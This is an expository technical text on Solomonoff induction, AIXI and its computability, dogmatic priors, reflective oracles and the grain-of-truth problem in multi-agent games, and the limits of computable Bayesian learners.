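For L = 30, the table has 2,147,483,647 answers. The count h takes 31 bits and L takes about 10, so M loses at most about 41 + c bits on the whole table. A predictor that assigns probability one half to every answer loses more than two billion. M loses at least one bit each time it assigns the correct answer a probability of one half or less, so it can do so at most about 41 + c times. Adding all 31-bit programs doubles the table's length but raises the bound by only about one bit.

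A hypothesis whose h is too small stops too early and prints a 0 for some program that halts later, so the data eventually contradict it. A hypothesis whose h is too large waits forever for another program to halt and prints nothing. The probability of the second kind of hypothesis is lost, which is one reason M is a semimeasure.

The loss cannot be much smaller than L bits either. Anyone with the table could run every program in it that halts, list the outputs, and find the first string missing from the list. No program of up to L bits prints that string, so a description of the table must take about L bits. If M's loss were much smaller, one could use M to build a shorter description of the table.

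A theorem that Janis Barzdins published in 1968 covers all tables of this kind. It applies to any set of whole numbers whose members a program can list, as a program can list the programs that halt. If n is known, describing which of the first n numbers belong to such a set takes at most log₂ n bits plus a constant, and for some sets log₂ n bits are necessary. *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* adds that the limit is 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant if the description must also specify n. The predictor doesn't need these extra bits, because a hypothesis that prints the table for all programs of up to L bits also predicts every shorter part of it.

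These short descriptions take an enormous time to unpack. Unpacking the one for the table above means waiting until the last of the h programs halts, and no computable function of L bounds the wait. *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008) gives the relevant part of Barzdins's lemma, which says there is a set of the same kind for which, under any computable time limit, a description of the first n answers needs at least some fixed fraction of n bits. If the fraction were one hundredth, a table of two billion answers would need at least 20 million bits. A computable predictor must therefore lose a fixed fraction of a bit per answer on such a table. M does much better because its definition counts only a program's length, not its running time.

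### The digits of Omega

The first 30 digits of Omega are enough to compute the whole table for L = 30. M also loses about 30 bits predicting these digits, apart from constants and logarithmic terms, but over only 30 observations.

Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, use a criterion of Leonid Levin's that makes this precise. A sequence passes every computable test for tosses of a fair coin exactly if there is a constant C such that M gives its first n bits a probability of at most C · 2^(−n), for every n. Omega passes these tests. The fair coin is also one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with some weight w, so

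$$n - \log_2 C \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{M(\Omega_{1:n})} \;\le\; n + \log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

M therefore loses about one bit per digit, and it beats coin-tossing by at most log₂ C bits in total. A gambler who follows M at even odds can multiply her money by at most a factor of C, however many digits she bets on.

The same contrast between Omega and the halting table appears in the length of their descriptions. A bound in *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity* implies that describing the first thousand digits of Omega takes at least about 983 bits, up to an additive constant, even when the number of digits is known. About ten bits are enough to describe the first thousand answers in a halting table.

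The universal predictor M does not foresee the digits of Omega, although some people have claimed that it does because it is itself uncomputable. Running M requires something like a halting oracle, and the claim confuses what the oracle's owner could compute, which includes the digits of Omega, with what M predicts. M's probabilities are an average over lower semicomputable hypotheses, each of which assigns the first n digits of Omega a probability of at most a constant times 2^(−n). An oracle lets someone calculate this average exactly, but it does not add a better hypothesis to it. Unlimited computing time helps with the halting table because the table has a short description, which the digits of Omega lack.

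Individual predictions can still differ from one half. A program can approximate some random sequences, such as Omega, from below. Hutter and Muchnik take such a sequence as the target and construct a semimeasure that spreads its probability evenly over all smaller sequences. When the target's next digit is 0, a 1 would make the sequence larger than the target, so the semimeasure gives all of the remaining probability to 0. The tradeoff is that it gives every 1 in the target a probability below one half. Adding enough of this semimeasure to a universal prior produces another universal prior, which gives infinitely many of the target's digits a probability of at least 2/3. Its total gain is still limited, because Levin's criterion applies to it too.

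Convergence with probability one does not imply convergence on every random sequence. Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2013 that every universal mixture fails to converge on some random sequences. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a mixture that does converge on all of them, but it is not universal, because it does not dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

Suppose a second source copies the first, so that each digit of Omega appears twice in a row. A computable predictor that gives probability 1/2 to each original digit and probability 1 to each copy loses n bits on n pairs, so M loses at most n bits plus a constant. For a million digits and their copies, M loses about one million bits in total instead of two million. The second source could also print a different Omega, since Omega depends on the programming language. With a long enough delay, a program could calculate the second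 source's digits from those already seen.

### Data with only some predictable bits

The regret bound limits the total regret over originals and copies together, so it does not settle whether M's probability for each copied digit approaches 1. Hutter had raised a more general form of this question in 2004. Suppose that every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable law. A child would soon learn to predict the even bits, but the convergence theorem does not apply, and researchers took years to find out whether the universal predictor would learn them.

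Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, found that the answer depends on what one does with the probability that M loses. The *normalised* predictor rescales M's two probabilities so that they sum to 1:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(b\mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

Let f be a computable rule that, given the bits so far, either predicts the next one or abstains. If f makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are correct, then the probability that the normalised predictor assigns to those bits converges to 1. The other bits can be anything, so this covers the copies of Omega's digits.

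The proof compares M with m(x), the probability that a random program prints x and then halts. It has three steps:

1. Take all programs that print the bits seen so far and then contradict a prediction of f. One can stop each program at its first disagreement with f, which turns it into a program that prints a finite string and halts. The probability that M gives to the wrong bit is therefore, up to a constant factor, the value of m for the string that ends in that bit.
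2. Changing the last bit of a string changes m by at most a constant factor, so the wrong bit gets no more than a constant times the value of m for the correct string.
3. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky had proved that m(x)/M(x) goes to zero along every infinite sequence. The wrong bit's share of the probability therefore goes to zero.

Without normalisation, the same pattern can prevent convergence. An algorithm starts with the empty string and, whenever the rising approximations to M for one continuation exceed 2^(−100), appends the opposite bit. It must eventually stop appending bits, because each step uses up at least 2^(−100) of the available probability. The two continuations of the final string then have a total probability of at most 2^(−99). But the final string has a short description, little more than the number 100, so its probability is at least about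 2^(−13), up to a constant factor. M therefore gives a probability of only about 2^(−86) to there being any next bit.

Lattimore and colleagues join increasingly extreme strings of this kind into one infinite sequence and write every bit twice. M's probability for the copied bits in this sequence does not converge to 1. The missing probability goes to the possibility that the sequence ends, rather than to the wrong bit. A predictor that always picks the more probable bit will therefore be right about the copies from some point on, with or without normalisation. Normalisation also preserves the regret bound, because it never lowers the probability of a string.

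The theorem matters for classification. Suppose a learner sees images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label. If a simple rule connects the labels to the images, the normalised predictor learns the labels even when no computable law describes which images arrive.

The theorem covers only rules f that give a result for every beginning of the actual sequence, even if the result is only to abstain. They need not give one for other strings. This excludes a rule that simulates the next program in the halting table, predicts a 1 if that program halts, and otherwise runs forever. The rule is right whenever it makes a prediction, but no program can turn all of its endless runs into explicit abstentions. Lattimore and colleagues suspected that the theorem fails for rules of this kind, but left the question open, along with how fast the predictor learns and whether it learns patterns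 that hold only with some computable probability.

### Computable methods in an uncomputable universe

Some people argue from the regret bound that Solomonoff induction works even if the universe is uncomputable. In their view, only the methods people use to make predictions need to be computable, because the universal predictor then does as well as any of them, up to a constant, in any universe. Sterkenburg compares this kind of argument to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which held that nobody can show that induction will succeed, but that it will succeed if any method does.

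For log loss, the argument is correct about every method in the mixture. It also covers people who use uncomputable devices, provided the devices' outputs are part of the data. A scientist who treats a mysterious signal as a halting oracle and calculates other predictions from it is following a computable method, so M's total log loss can exceed hers by at most a constant. This bound does not establish whether M's success would amount to a belief that the signal is a halting oracle.

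The argument fails for rivals outside the mixture. If the scientist privately consulted a halting oracle, she could predict the digits of Omega without any loss, and M would fall about one bit further behind with every digit. Hutter and Muchnik show how to construct a sequence that is just as bad for M. The nth digit is 0 if M assigns probability at most 2^(−n) to the string formed by appending 0 to the previous digits, and 1 otherwise. M then loses at least n bits on the first n digits, while a halting oracle is enough to generate the whole sequence.

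A law can be too far from every computable law for M's predictions to converge to it, even if it leaves a lot to chance. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 when the next digit of Omega is 1, and 0.1 when it is 0. Someone who knew Omega would have an average log loss of about 0.47 bits per toss. Without those digits, the results look like tosses of a fair coin, so M's average log loss is about one bit per toss. The difference of 0.53 bits per toss never shrinks, so M's predictions do not converge to the true probabilities.

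The constant can also make the guarantee useless in practice. If the shortest program for a person's way of making predictions were 10¹⁵ bits long, the bound would allow M to lose one bit more than that person on each of the first 10¹⁵ observations. Hutter accepts that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary, and suggests giving the predictor all our scientific knowledge as earlier data. This helps if the knowledge makes the person's method much shorter to describe.

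Sterkenburg raises a more basic objection. If only computable methods count as possible, the universal predictor is not itself a possible method, so its success does not show that anyone could do as well by following it.

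## AIXI in worlds that contain oracles or other AIXI agents

The regret bound compares predictors on the same data, but an agent's data depend on its actions. The agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it can predict everything it sees almost perfectly and still miss most of the reward available in its world.

An agent could be placed in a room with a halting oracle in a box. Each day a screen shows the next program on a standard list, and the agent can say whether the program halts or decline to answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining earns 0.1. The agent would earn 1 every day by consulting the box. If it always declines, it soon predicts the next program and the reward of 0.1 with near certainty, so its prediction loss stays small. But it gives up 0.9 every day and could find this out only by using the box.

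### Dogmatic priors

AIXI can behave like the agent that always declines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how to choose a universal prior that makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy π, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. They start from an ordinary universal mixture ξ, the counterpart of M for environments that respond to actions. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, and pays nothing ever again once the agent departs from π. Since ν is lower semicomputable, a universal prior may give it a large weight:

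$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so no observation changes their relative weights. Let ε be 0.01 and let π be "always decline". On a scale where future reward is worth between 0 and 1, consulting the box is worth 0 if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is, so its expected value is less than 0.01. Declining is worth about 0.1. The agent keeps declining as long as it expects declining to earn more than 0.01.

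As a predictor, ξ′ is almost as good as ξ. It assigns every string at least ε/2 times the probability that ξ assigns, so with ε = 0.01 its total log loss on any data is at most 7.6 bits higher than that of ξ. Yet the agent forever misses out on nine tenths of the available reward.

Leike and Hutter also prove that for every computable policy and every ε > 0, there is a universal prior with which AIXI earns within ε of what that policy earns in any environment, computable or not. A suitable prior can therefore make AIXI ignore an oracle in its world. Even in a simple prediction task where each correct bit earns a reward of 1, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing. Such a prior works by making AIXI expect future punishment if it deviates from the policy, so it has no effect on an agent that cares only about its next reward.

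Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the universal machines behind these priors are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI fails to learn to act optimally even in some computable environments, because it explores too little. An uncomputable world adds a second difficulty, since even the theorem that AIXI learns to correctly predict the rewards of its own policy relies on the true environment being in the class AIXI considers.

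Dogmatic priors also weaken the claim that AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence. AIXI gets the highest score only if the measure and the agent use the same universal machine. If they use different machines, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

### AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter work out how powerful an oracle each ideal agent would need. The table gives their main results. Level Δ₃ requires an oracle for the halting problem of machines that have a halting oracle, and Δ₄ requires an oracle for the halting problem of machines that have the Δ₃ oracle. "Near-optimal" means the agent's expected reward is always within some fixed ε of the best possible. A Σ₁-hard task is at least as hard as the halting problem, and a Π₂-hard task is at least as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input.

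| Model | Sufficient level | Proven difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's M, probability of a string | Σ₁ | not computable |
| Solomonoff's M, prediction of the next bit | Δ₂ | neither Σ₁ nor Π₁ |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime, exact | Δ₃ | Σ₁-hard |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime, near-optimal | Δ₂ | Σ₁-hard |
| AIXI with an infinite future, original definition, exact | Δ₄ | Π₂-hard |
| AIXI with an infinite future, original definition, near-optimal | Δ₃ | Π₂-hard |
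| AIXI with an infinite future, revised definition, exact | Δ₃ | Σ₁-hard |
| AIXI with an infinite future, revised definition, near-optimal | Δ₂ | Σ₁-hard |

The hardness results for AIXI hold for particular universal machines. For every universal machine, Leike and Hutter prove at least that AIXI is not computable.

AIXI is further from computable than Solomonoff's predictor for two reasons. One is that it must choose between actions. Suppose a program approximates the values of two actions ever more closely. If the values differ, the program eventually ranks them correctly. If they are equal, the order of its estimates may keep changing, so its choice may never settle. Either action would do, but detecting the tie takes a stronger oracle. A near-optimal agent avoids the problem because it can stop calculating once its estimates are accurate enough.

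The other feature is that the original definition counts rewards only in histories that go on forever. If one action earns a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another earns 0.01 and then nothing more in an environment that continues forever, the original AIXI chooses the second. Calculating such values requires determining whether an environment keeps producing observations forever, which is a Π₂ question. As a result, even near-optimal AIXI is not limit computable for some universal machines.

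Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward, even if the environment later ends. Extending the calculation further into the future can then only raise the total, so an AIXI agent that may fall short of optimal by ε is limit computable, even if ε shrinks to zero over time. For the exactly optimal agent under this definition, they prove only that computing it is at least as hard as the halting problem, which leaves open whether it is limit computable.

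### What happens when someone builds AIXI

Near-optimal AIXI is limit computable, so engineers with a halting oracle could run a version whose shortfall from optimal performance shrinks to zero. A closed timelike curve might provide such an oracle.

The oracle also makes it possible to build an environment that defeats AIXI. Leike and Hutter describe such an environment in their proof that AIXI is not computable. It simulates the agent's policy and gives no reward while the agent matches the simulation. After the first departure, it gives a reward of 1 forever. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, and it would belong to AIXI's class of hypotheses. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy, while the environment's positive weight in the prior would give departing a fixed positive value. The optimal policy would then be to depart, which contradicts the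 assumption that the simulated policy was optimal.

With a halting oracle, the engineers can build both the agent and this environment. The agent never receives any reward, although a single different action would have given it full reward from then on. The environment lies outside the class that the theorems about AIXI cover, so this result does not contradict them.

Adding the oracle to the agent's hypotheses does not solve the problem. If the hypotheses can use a halting oracle, the best predictor for them needs a stronger oracle. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the same thing happens with every deterministic oracle.

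### The grain-of-truth problem

The standard example of an uncomputable environment is one that contains another AIXI agent. When two AIXI agents interact, each is part of the other's environment. Each considers every computable opponent, but AIXI is itself uncomputable, so neither agent's hypotheses include the other.

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever and always choose the best response to their beliefs. They showed that if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, play approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. They called this positive probability a grain of truth. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who believe their opponents belong to it. The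 class of all strategies is too large because it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive probability.

It is easy to find a small class of strategies that has a grain of truth, but adding a single strategy can remove that property. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The class contains the strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class, so the class has a grain of truth. If "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best response may fall outside the class. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments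 it considers, which makes it hard for the class of environments to include the agent itself.

If each player tries to simulate the other, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever finishes.

### How reflective oracles work

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed an oracle that answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. A query (T, x, p) asks whether the machine T, which may toss coins, outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than p. The oracle O is *reflective* if its answers obey two rules:

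$$P(T^O(x)=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$P(T^O(x)=0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

Here T<sup>O</sup> is the machine T with access to O. Neither rule applies when T<sup>O</sup> outputs 1 with probability exactly p, and they may also not apply when T<sup>O</sup> sometimes runs forever. In these cases, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

This freedom gets around Turing's contradiction. Suppose T queries the oracle about whether T outputs 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, T always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, T always outputs 1, so the oracle is wrong in both cases. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, T outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and neither rule applies. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin toss. Deutsch resolved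 the paradox of the flipped bit on a closed timelike curve in the same way.

A single oracle must be consistent on all such queries at once. In the example, let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that T outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. The oracle must answer yes if q is below one half and no if q is above one half, and it may randomise in any proportion if q is exactly one half. The graph of the permitted probability of yes against q steps down from 1 to 0, with a vertical line at one half joining the two levels. The diagonal, where the permitted probability equals q, must cross that line. Without randomised answers, the graph would have no vertical line and the diagonal would not meet it.

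*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general proof in detail. The proof uses the same idea in infinitely many dimensions. A candidate solution assigns an answer probability to every query and an output probability to every machine at every stage of its run. The rules map each candidate to a set of permitted corrections. Each set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted corrections is also permitted, and the sets do not jump as the candidate changes. Kakutani's theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinite dimensions, then guarantees that some candidate is one of its own permitted corrections, and that candidate is a reflective oracle.

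The fixed-point theorem does not give a way to find the oracle, but Leike and colleagues showed that a search can approach one. At stage k, a program considers tables that answer the first k queries with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2^(−k). It can check a table in finite time by running the machines in those queries for k steps. If a table violates the rules, the program goes back and tries another. Each stage has only finitely many tables, and at least one chain of tables never fails, so the program eventually settles on an answer to each query, which makes the resulting oracle limit computable.

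Such an oracle cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, a machine with access to it could calculate any limit computable quantity. Some machine could then calculate, to within one third, the oracle's answer to a question about that machine's output, and output the opposite. The machine's output would not be random, so the oracle would have to answer with certainty, and its answer would be wrong. Reflective oracles resemble arbitration oracles, which give a program's output if it halts and an arbitrary 0 or 1 if it doesn't.

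### Agents that share a reflective oracle

Leike and colleagues fix one reflective oracle O and use as hypotheses all environments that a machine with access to O can generate. If a machine sometimes runs forever, the oracle's answers determine how to distribute the lost probability, so every hypothesis is a proper measure. The class contains every computable environment and a mixture that dominates all its members.

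The best response to this mixture is computable with O as well. Ties between actions, which made exact AIXI so hard to compute, are harmless here. To choose between actions α and β with values V(α) and V(β), the agent constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

and asks O whether this exceeds one half. If one action is better, the oracle must identify it. If they are equal, the oracle may answer either way, and either answer is right. A world that contains other such agents therefore belongs to the class that each of them considers. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds that the class contains every modification of the agent that a machine with O can compute.

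A simulator that predicts the agent's probabilities no longer has the advantage it had over AIXI. It can query the oracle about the agent, but when the agent's choice depends on a random answer from the oracle, the simulator cannot predict that answer.

Even with a grain of truth, agents may play badly. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they don't. Suppose that neither knows what game it is playing, and that dogmatic priors keep the first repeating heads, heads, tails and the second always playing heads. The first wins two rounds in three and the second wins one. Each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but neither tries because its prior leads it to expect disaster if it changes its play.

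*Thompson sampling* avoids this. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again, so it keeps trying policies that a Bayesian agent would avoid. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents do this, then in any computable environment with several agents, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The agents need not know the game or even that other agents exist. But they learn only about situations that arise, and they may respond badly in others. Exploration can also be harmful when a single wrong action does permanent damage.

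### Results since 2025

The 2016 paper also stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian agents that know the game and share a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of that paper's three authors, point out that it did not prove this or construct the class of strategies the theorem needs. They do both, and extend the oracles from two actions to any finite number.

Their class contains every strategy that a machine with O can compute, including all computable strategies. Players who know the game start with a prior over this whole class and always choose the best response to their beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in any computable game repeated forever, such players almost surely reach a time after which their play closely resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players need not assume that their opponents are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players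 who care little about later rounds end up choosing almost at random, even though a Bayesian agent never needs to randomise.

Earlier impossibility theorems, such as John Nachbar's, seemed to rule out such a result. Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every randomised strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomised strategy would take with reasonable probability. The reflective class does not meet this condition, because it contains a strategy that uses the oracle to differ from every deterministic strategy in the class at some point.

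Wyeth and colleagues also extend the result for Thompson sampling in unknown games, but they require that the prior weights sum to 1 and that a machine with O can calculate them. Otherwise the agent might get stuck while drawing an environment. They concede that the assumption that all players use the same reflective oracle is hard to justify. Engineers with a halting oracle could calculate a limit computable reflective oracle and install it in every agent, but agents that arose independently might have different ones, and the theorems do not cover that case.

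*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes the boundary between agent and environment. The agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including its own behaviour, so it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The hypothesis class includes all computable universes, and the paper uses reflective oracles to ensure that it also includes universes containing such agents.

These agents can treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. If two exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma, each can reason that the other will probably do as it does, and so cooperate. Unlike the convergence theorem for Nash equilibrium, the main theorem here guarantees that each agent's policy eventually comes close to a best response according to its own beliefs, which may include false beliefs about actions it never tries. An agent that correctly predicts what does happen may therefore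 still not get a high reward.

Kusum's result concerns prediction alone, but it allows part of the data to come from any process at all. Suppose a computable rule gives a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the probability that the next bit is a 1. The rule may leave the range from 0 to 1 open where it has nothing to say. If the true probabilities stay within these limits and d<sub>t</sub> is the distance from the predictor's probability to the permitted range at time t, then

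$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\Big] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\,\big(K(l,u)+C\big)$$

Here K(l, u) is the length of the shortest description of both limits and C is a constant. The bound has the same form as the one for M, but it depends only on the length of the rule and not on the process that generates the rest of the data.

The proof compares the predictor with a corrected copy of itself, which moves each probability that falls outside the range to the nearest limit. The reflective predictor's probabilities are computable with O, so the corrected copy is one of the predictor's hypotheses and the regret bound applies to it. This argument does not work for Solomonoff's M, because a hypothesis built from M's predictions need not belong to M's class. Kusum also shows that the reflective predictor learns computable patterns that hold only with some probability. Whether normalised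 M learns them is still an open question.

### Uncomputable processes that remain outside

If the reflective oracle O is limit computable, so are the probabilities of every environment in its class, which therefore contains nothing above the limit computable level. The class also leaves out some limit computable processes. It cannot contain an environment that prints the true answers to the halting problem with certainty, because a machine with O could then decide halting. For the same reason, it excludes the digits of Omega and a coin whose bias encodes the halting answers. These agents can reason about one another, but the halting box in the room is outside their class, just as it is outside AIXI's.

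A different reflective oracle could include the halting box among the agents' hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues note that any measure is computable with some reflective oracle. If a machine never outputs anything, the rules do not restrict how an oracle distributes its lost probability, so one possible oracle assigns it to the true halting answers. But this oracle is not limit computable, so a halting oracle would not be enough to run the agents that share it. No single reflective oracle can cover every possible environment, because only countably many machines can use each oracle and there are uncountably many environments.

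## Learners that are themselves computable

No ordinary computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, exact AIXI or an agent with a reflective oracle. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild argues that a rule of rationality that no computable agent could follow is not a norm for real agents, and proposes studying Bayesian agents whose beliefs a Turing machine can compute. Such learners fail even in some computable worlds, and a halting oracle in their environment would prevent some of these failures.

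### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam published his argument in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Take any predictor p for which a program can calculate the probability of the next bit to any desired precision. The following procedure generates a sequence on which p keeps failing:

1. Start with the empty string.
2. Calculate, to within 0.01, the probability that p gives to a 0 as the next bit.
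3. If the result is at least 0.5, append a 1. Otherwise, append a 0.
4. Go back to step 2 with the longer string.

For any computable predictor p, a program can generate a sequence by repeatedly appending a bit to which p assigns a probability of at most 0.51. The probability p assigns to the correct bit never approaches 1, and p's log loss is at least 0.97 bits at every step. A predictor that runs the program has zero loss, so p's regret relative to it grows without limit. Therefore, no computable predictor converges to the correct bits on every computable sequence.

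The sequence can be very simple. Laplace's rule gives the more frequent bit a higher probability, so the procedure always appends the rarer bit and produces 1, 0, 1, 0, .... Adding "the bits alternate" to the rule's hypotheses would handle this sequence, but the improved predictor would also be computable, so it would fail on another one.

Sterkenburg treats the result as a conflict between two reasonable requirements for a universal method: it should learn every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. Solomonoff's predictor meets only the first.

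### What a computable Bayesian gives up

The proof assumes that p always gives an answer. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes a program by Karlis Podnieks that sometimes runs forever without giving one. Given n bits, it runs the programs numbered up to log₂ n in parallel until one of them has reproduced all n bits and printed another, which becomes the prediction. Each wrong prediction rules out the program that made it, so there are at most about 20 wrong predictions in the first million bits. If program N generates the data, the search always succeeds after 2^N bits, but before that it may run forever. The error rate therefore goes to zero on every computable sequence. Podnieks also proved that no program can keep the number of failures finite on all of them.

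A Bayesian learner with a computable prior always has a probability for the next bit, so Putnam's construction applies to it. Belot uses *self-describing* sequences to show how this limits the learner. Each of these sequences starts with k zeros followed by a 1, and program number k generates the whole sequence. They are easy to learn. Predicting 0 until the first 1 appears, counting the zeros, and then running the program with that number leads to only one mistake.

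Yet no computable prior becomes confident about all self-describing sequences. For any such prior and each k, there is a sequence that starts with k zeros and a 1, then follows Putnam's construction against the prior. The recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that refer to themselves, guarantees that for some k the sequence is the output of program k. That sequence is self-describing, and after the opening the prior never gives its next bit a probability above 0.51.

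A computable Bayesian can still learn these sequences by keeping its probabilities close to 1/2. Its prior gives a 0 probability exactly 1/2 while some other prediction program is still running. If that program outputs a 0 after k steps, the prior raises this probability by 10^(−k−1), and if it outputs a 1, the prior lowers it by the same amount. After eight steps, for example, the predicted bit has probability 0.500000001. The Bayesian therefore always gives the higher probability to the bit the program predicts. Belot calls this *diffident* learning. It is of little use to a gambler, because the log loss stays close to one bit per observation even when every prediction is correct.

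Belot also proves that a computable prior which learns all self-describing sequences, even diffidently, cannot put probability one on the computable sequences. Suppose an agent is certain that nature contains no hypercomputation or randomness, so that its data must be computable. If it builds this certainty into its prior, it cannot learn some patterns that a simple program can learn. To be able to learn them, it must give positive probability to uncomputable sequences, which it is certain cannot occur.

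Computability also restricts learners that classify examples. In the *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") model, a learner sees random labelled examples and must, with high probability, find a rule almost as accurate as the best one in a given class. With unlimited computing power, this is possible exactly when the class has a finite *VC dimension*, meaning there is a limit to how many examples its rules can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners*, constructed a class with a finite VC dimension that no computable learner can learn, even if it may answer with rules from outside the class. A finite VC dimension guarantees that every large enough set of examples has a labelling that no rule in the class produces. *Find a witness or shatter* (2023) identifies the missing condition, which is that a program must be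 able to find such a labelling when given the set.

The class of all computable rules has an infinite VC dimension, so no number of examples fixed in advance is enough to learn it. *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers* (Soloveichik, 2008) shows that a program can still learn this class if it decides for itself when it has seen enough examples. But no limit on the number of examples it needs holds for every distribution of examples, solely because the learner must be computable.

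### Approximations that never agree

Putnam's argument shows that defenders of Solomonoff's method give conflicting replies to two common objections. The first objection is that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and defenders reply that any two universal priors almost surely converge on the same predictions. The second is that nobody can compute the prior, and they reply that one can approximate it, for example by limiting how long each program may run.

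Any usable approximation is a computable prior, so it gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another approximation may give that sequence positive probability. Laplace's rule and a half-and-half mixture of that rule with "the bits alternate" are two such priors. On the data 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the mixture approaches certainty that the alternation will continue forever, while Laplace's rule gives this probability zero however long the alternation has lasted. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved more generally in 2018 that if one prior gives positive probability to an event to which another gives probability zero, the first also gives positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

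If we accept only approximations that rule out the same events, they will all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption the universal prior was supposed to avoid. A defender of the universal prior must therefore choose between that prior, which nobody can use, and a usable one whose arbitrary features may affect its predictions no matter how much data we collect.

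One possible solution is to adopt the universal prior itself and use the approximations only as aids to calculation. But it is doubtful that a physical agent could have such a prior if everything it does is computable. This objection would be weaker in a world with hypercomputation.

### Learning with a halting oracle

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied learners that look for a program that generates their data. After each bit, the learner guesses a program. It *identifies* a computable sequence *in the limit* if from some point on it always guesses the same program, and that program generates the sequence.

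No unaided computable learner can identify every computable sequence. Suppose that one could. After any finite data σ, the learner must eventually change its guess on at least one of two continuations, all zeros or all ones, because no single program generates both sequences. A program can search for such a change and append the bits that cause it. If it repeats this forever, it generates a computable sequence on which the learner never stops changing its guess.

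A halting oracle removes the obstacle. Fortnow, Gasarch and colleagues, in *Extremes in the Degrees of Inferability*, credit Gold with the following procedure, which the learner carries out after each new bit:

1. Take the first program on a fixed list.
2. Ask the oracle whether the program halts on every position seen so far. If it doesn't, move on to the next program and repeat this step.
3. Run the program on those positions. If any output differs from the data, move on to the next program and return to step 2.
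4. Name the program that has passed both tests.

Every wrong program eventually prints a wrong bit or hangs at some position, and a correct program never does either. If the first correct program is number 1,000, the learner changes its guess at most 999 times. Without the oracle, the learner could wait forever on a program that hangs, or discard a correct program that is merely slow.

The learner never finds out that it has finished, and it has to keep asking the oracle about its current guess. Fortnow and colleagues prove that finitely many questions to a halting oracle would give the learner no advantage over an ordinary program. An ordinary program could replace the oracle by assuming that every program runs forever until it observes that program halting. If the learner asks only finitely many questions, all of these assumptions are eventually correct, and from then on the ordinary program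 makes the same guesses. With a stronger oracle that reports whether a program halts on *every* input, the learner needs only finitely many questions, since one per program is enough. But no oracle is strong enough if the number of questions has a fixed limit.

*Inductive inference and unsolvability* (Adleman and Blum, 1991) shows that an oracle allows a learner to identify every computable sequence exactly when the oracle is *high*. This means that the halting problem for machines with that oracle is at least as hard as the halting problem for machines with a halting oracle. Donald Martin had earlier proved that an oracle is high exactly when it can compute a function that eventually exceeds every computable function.

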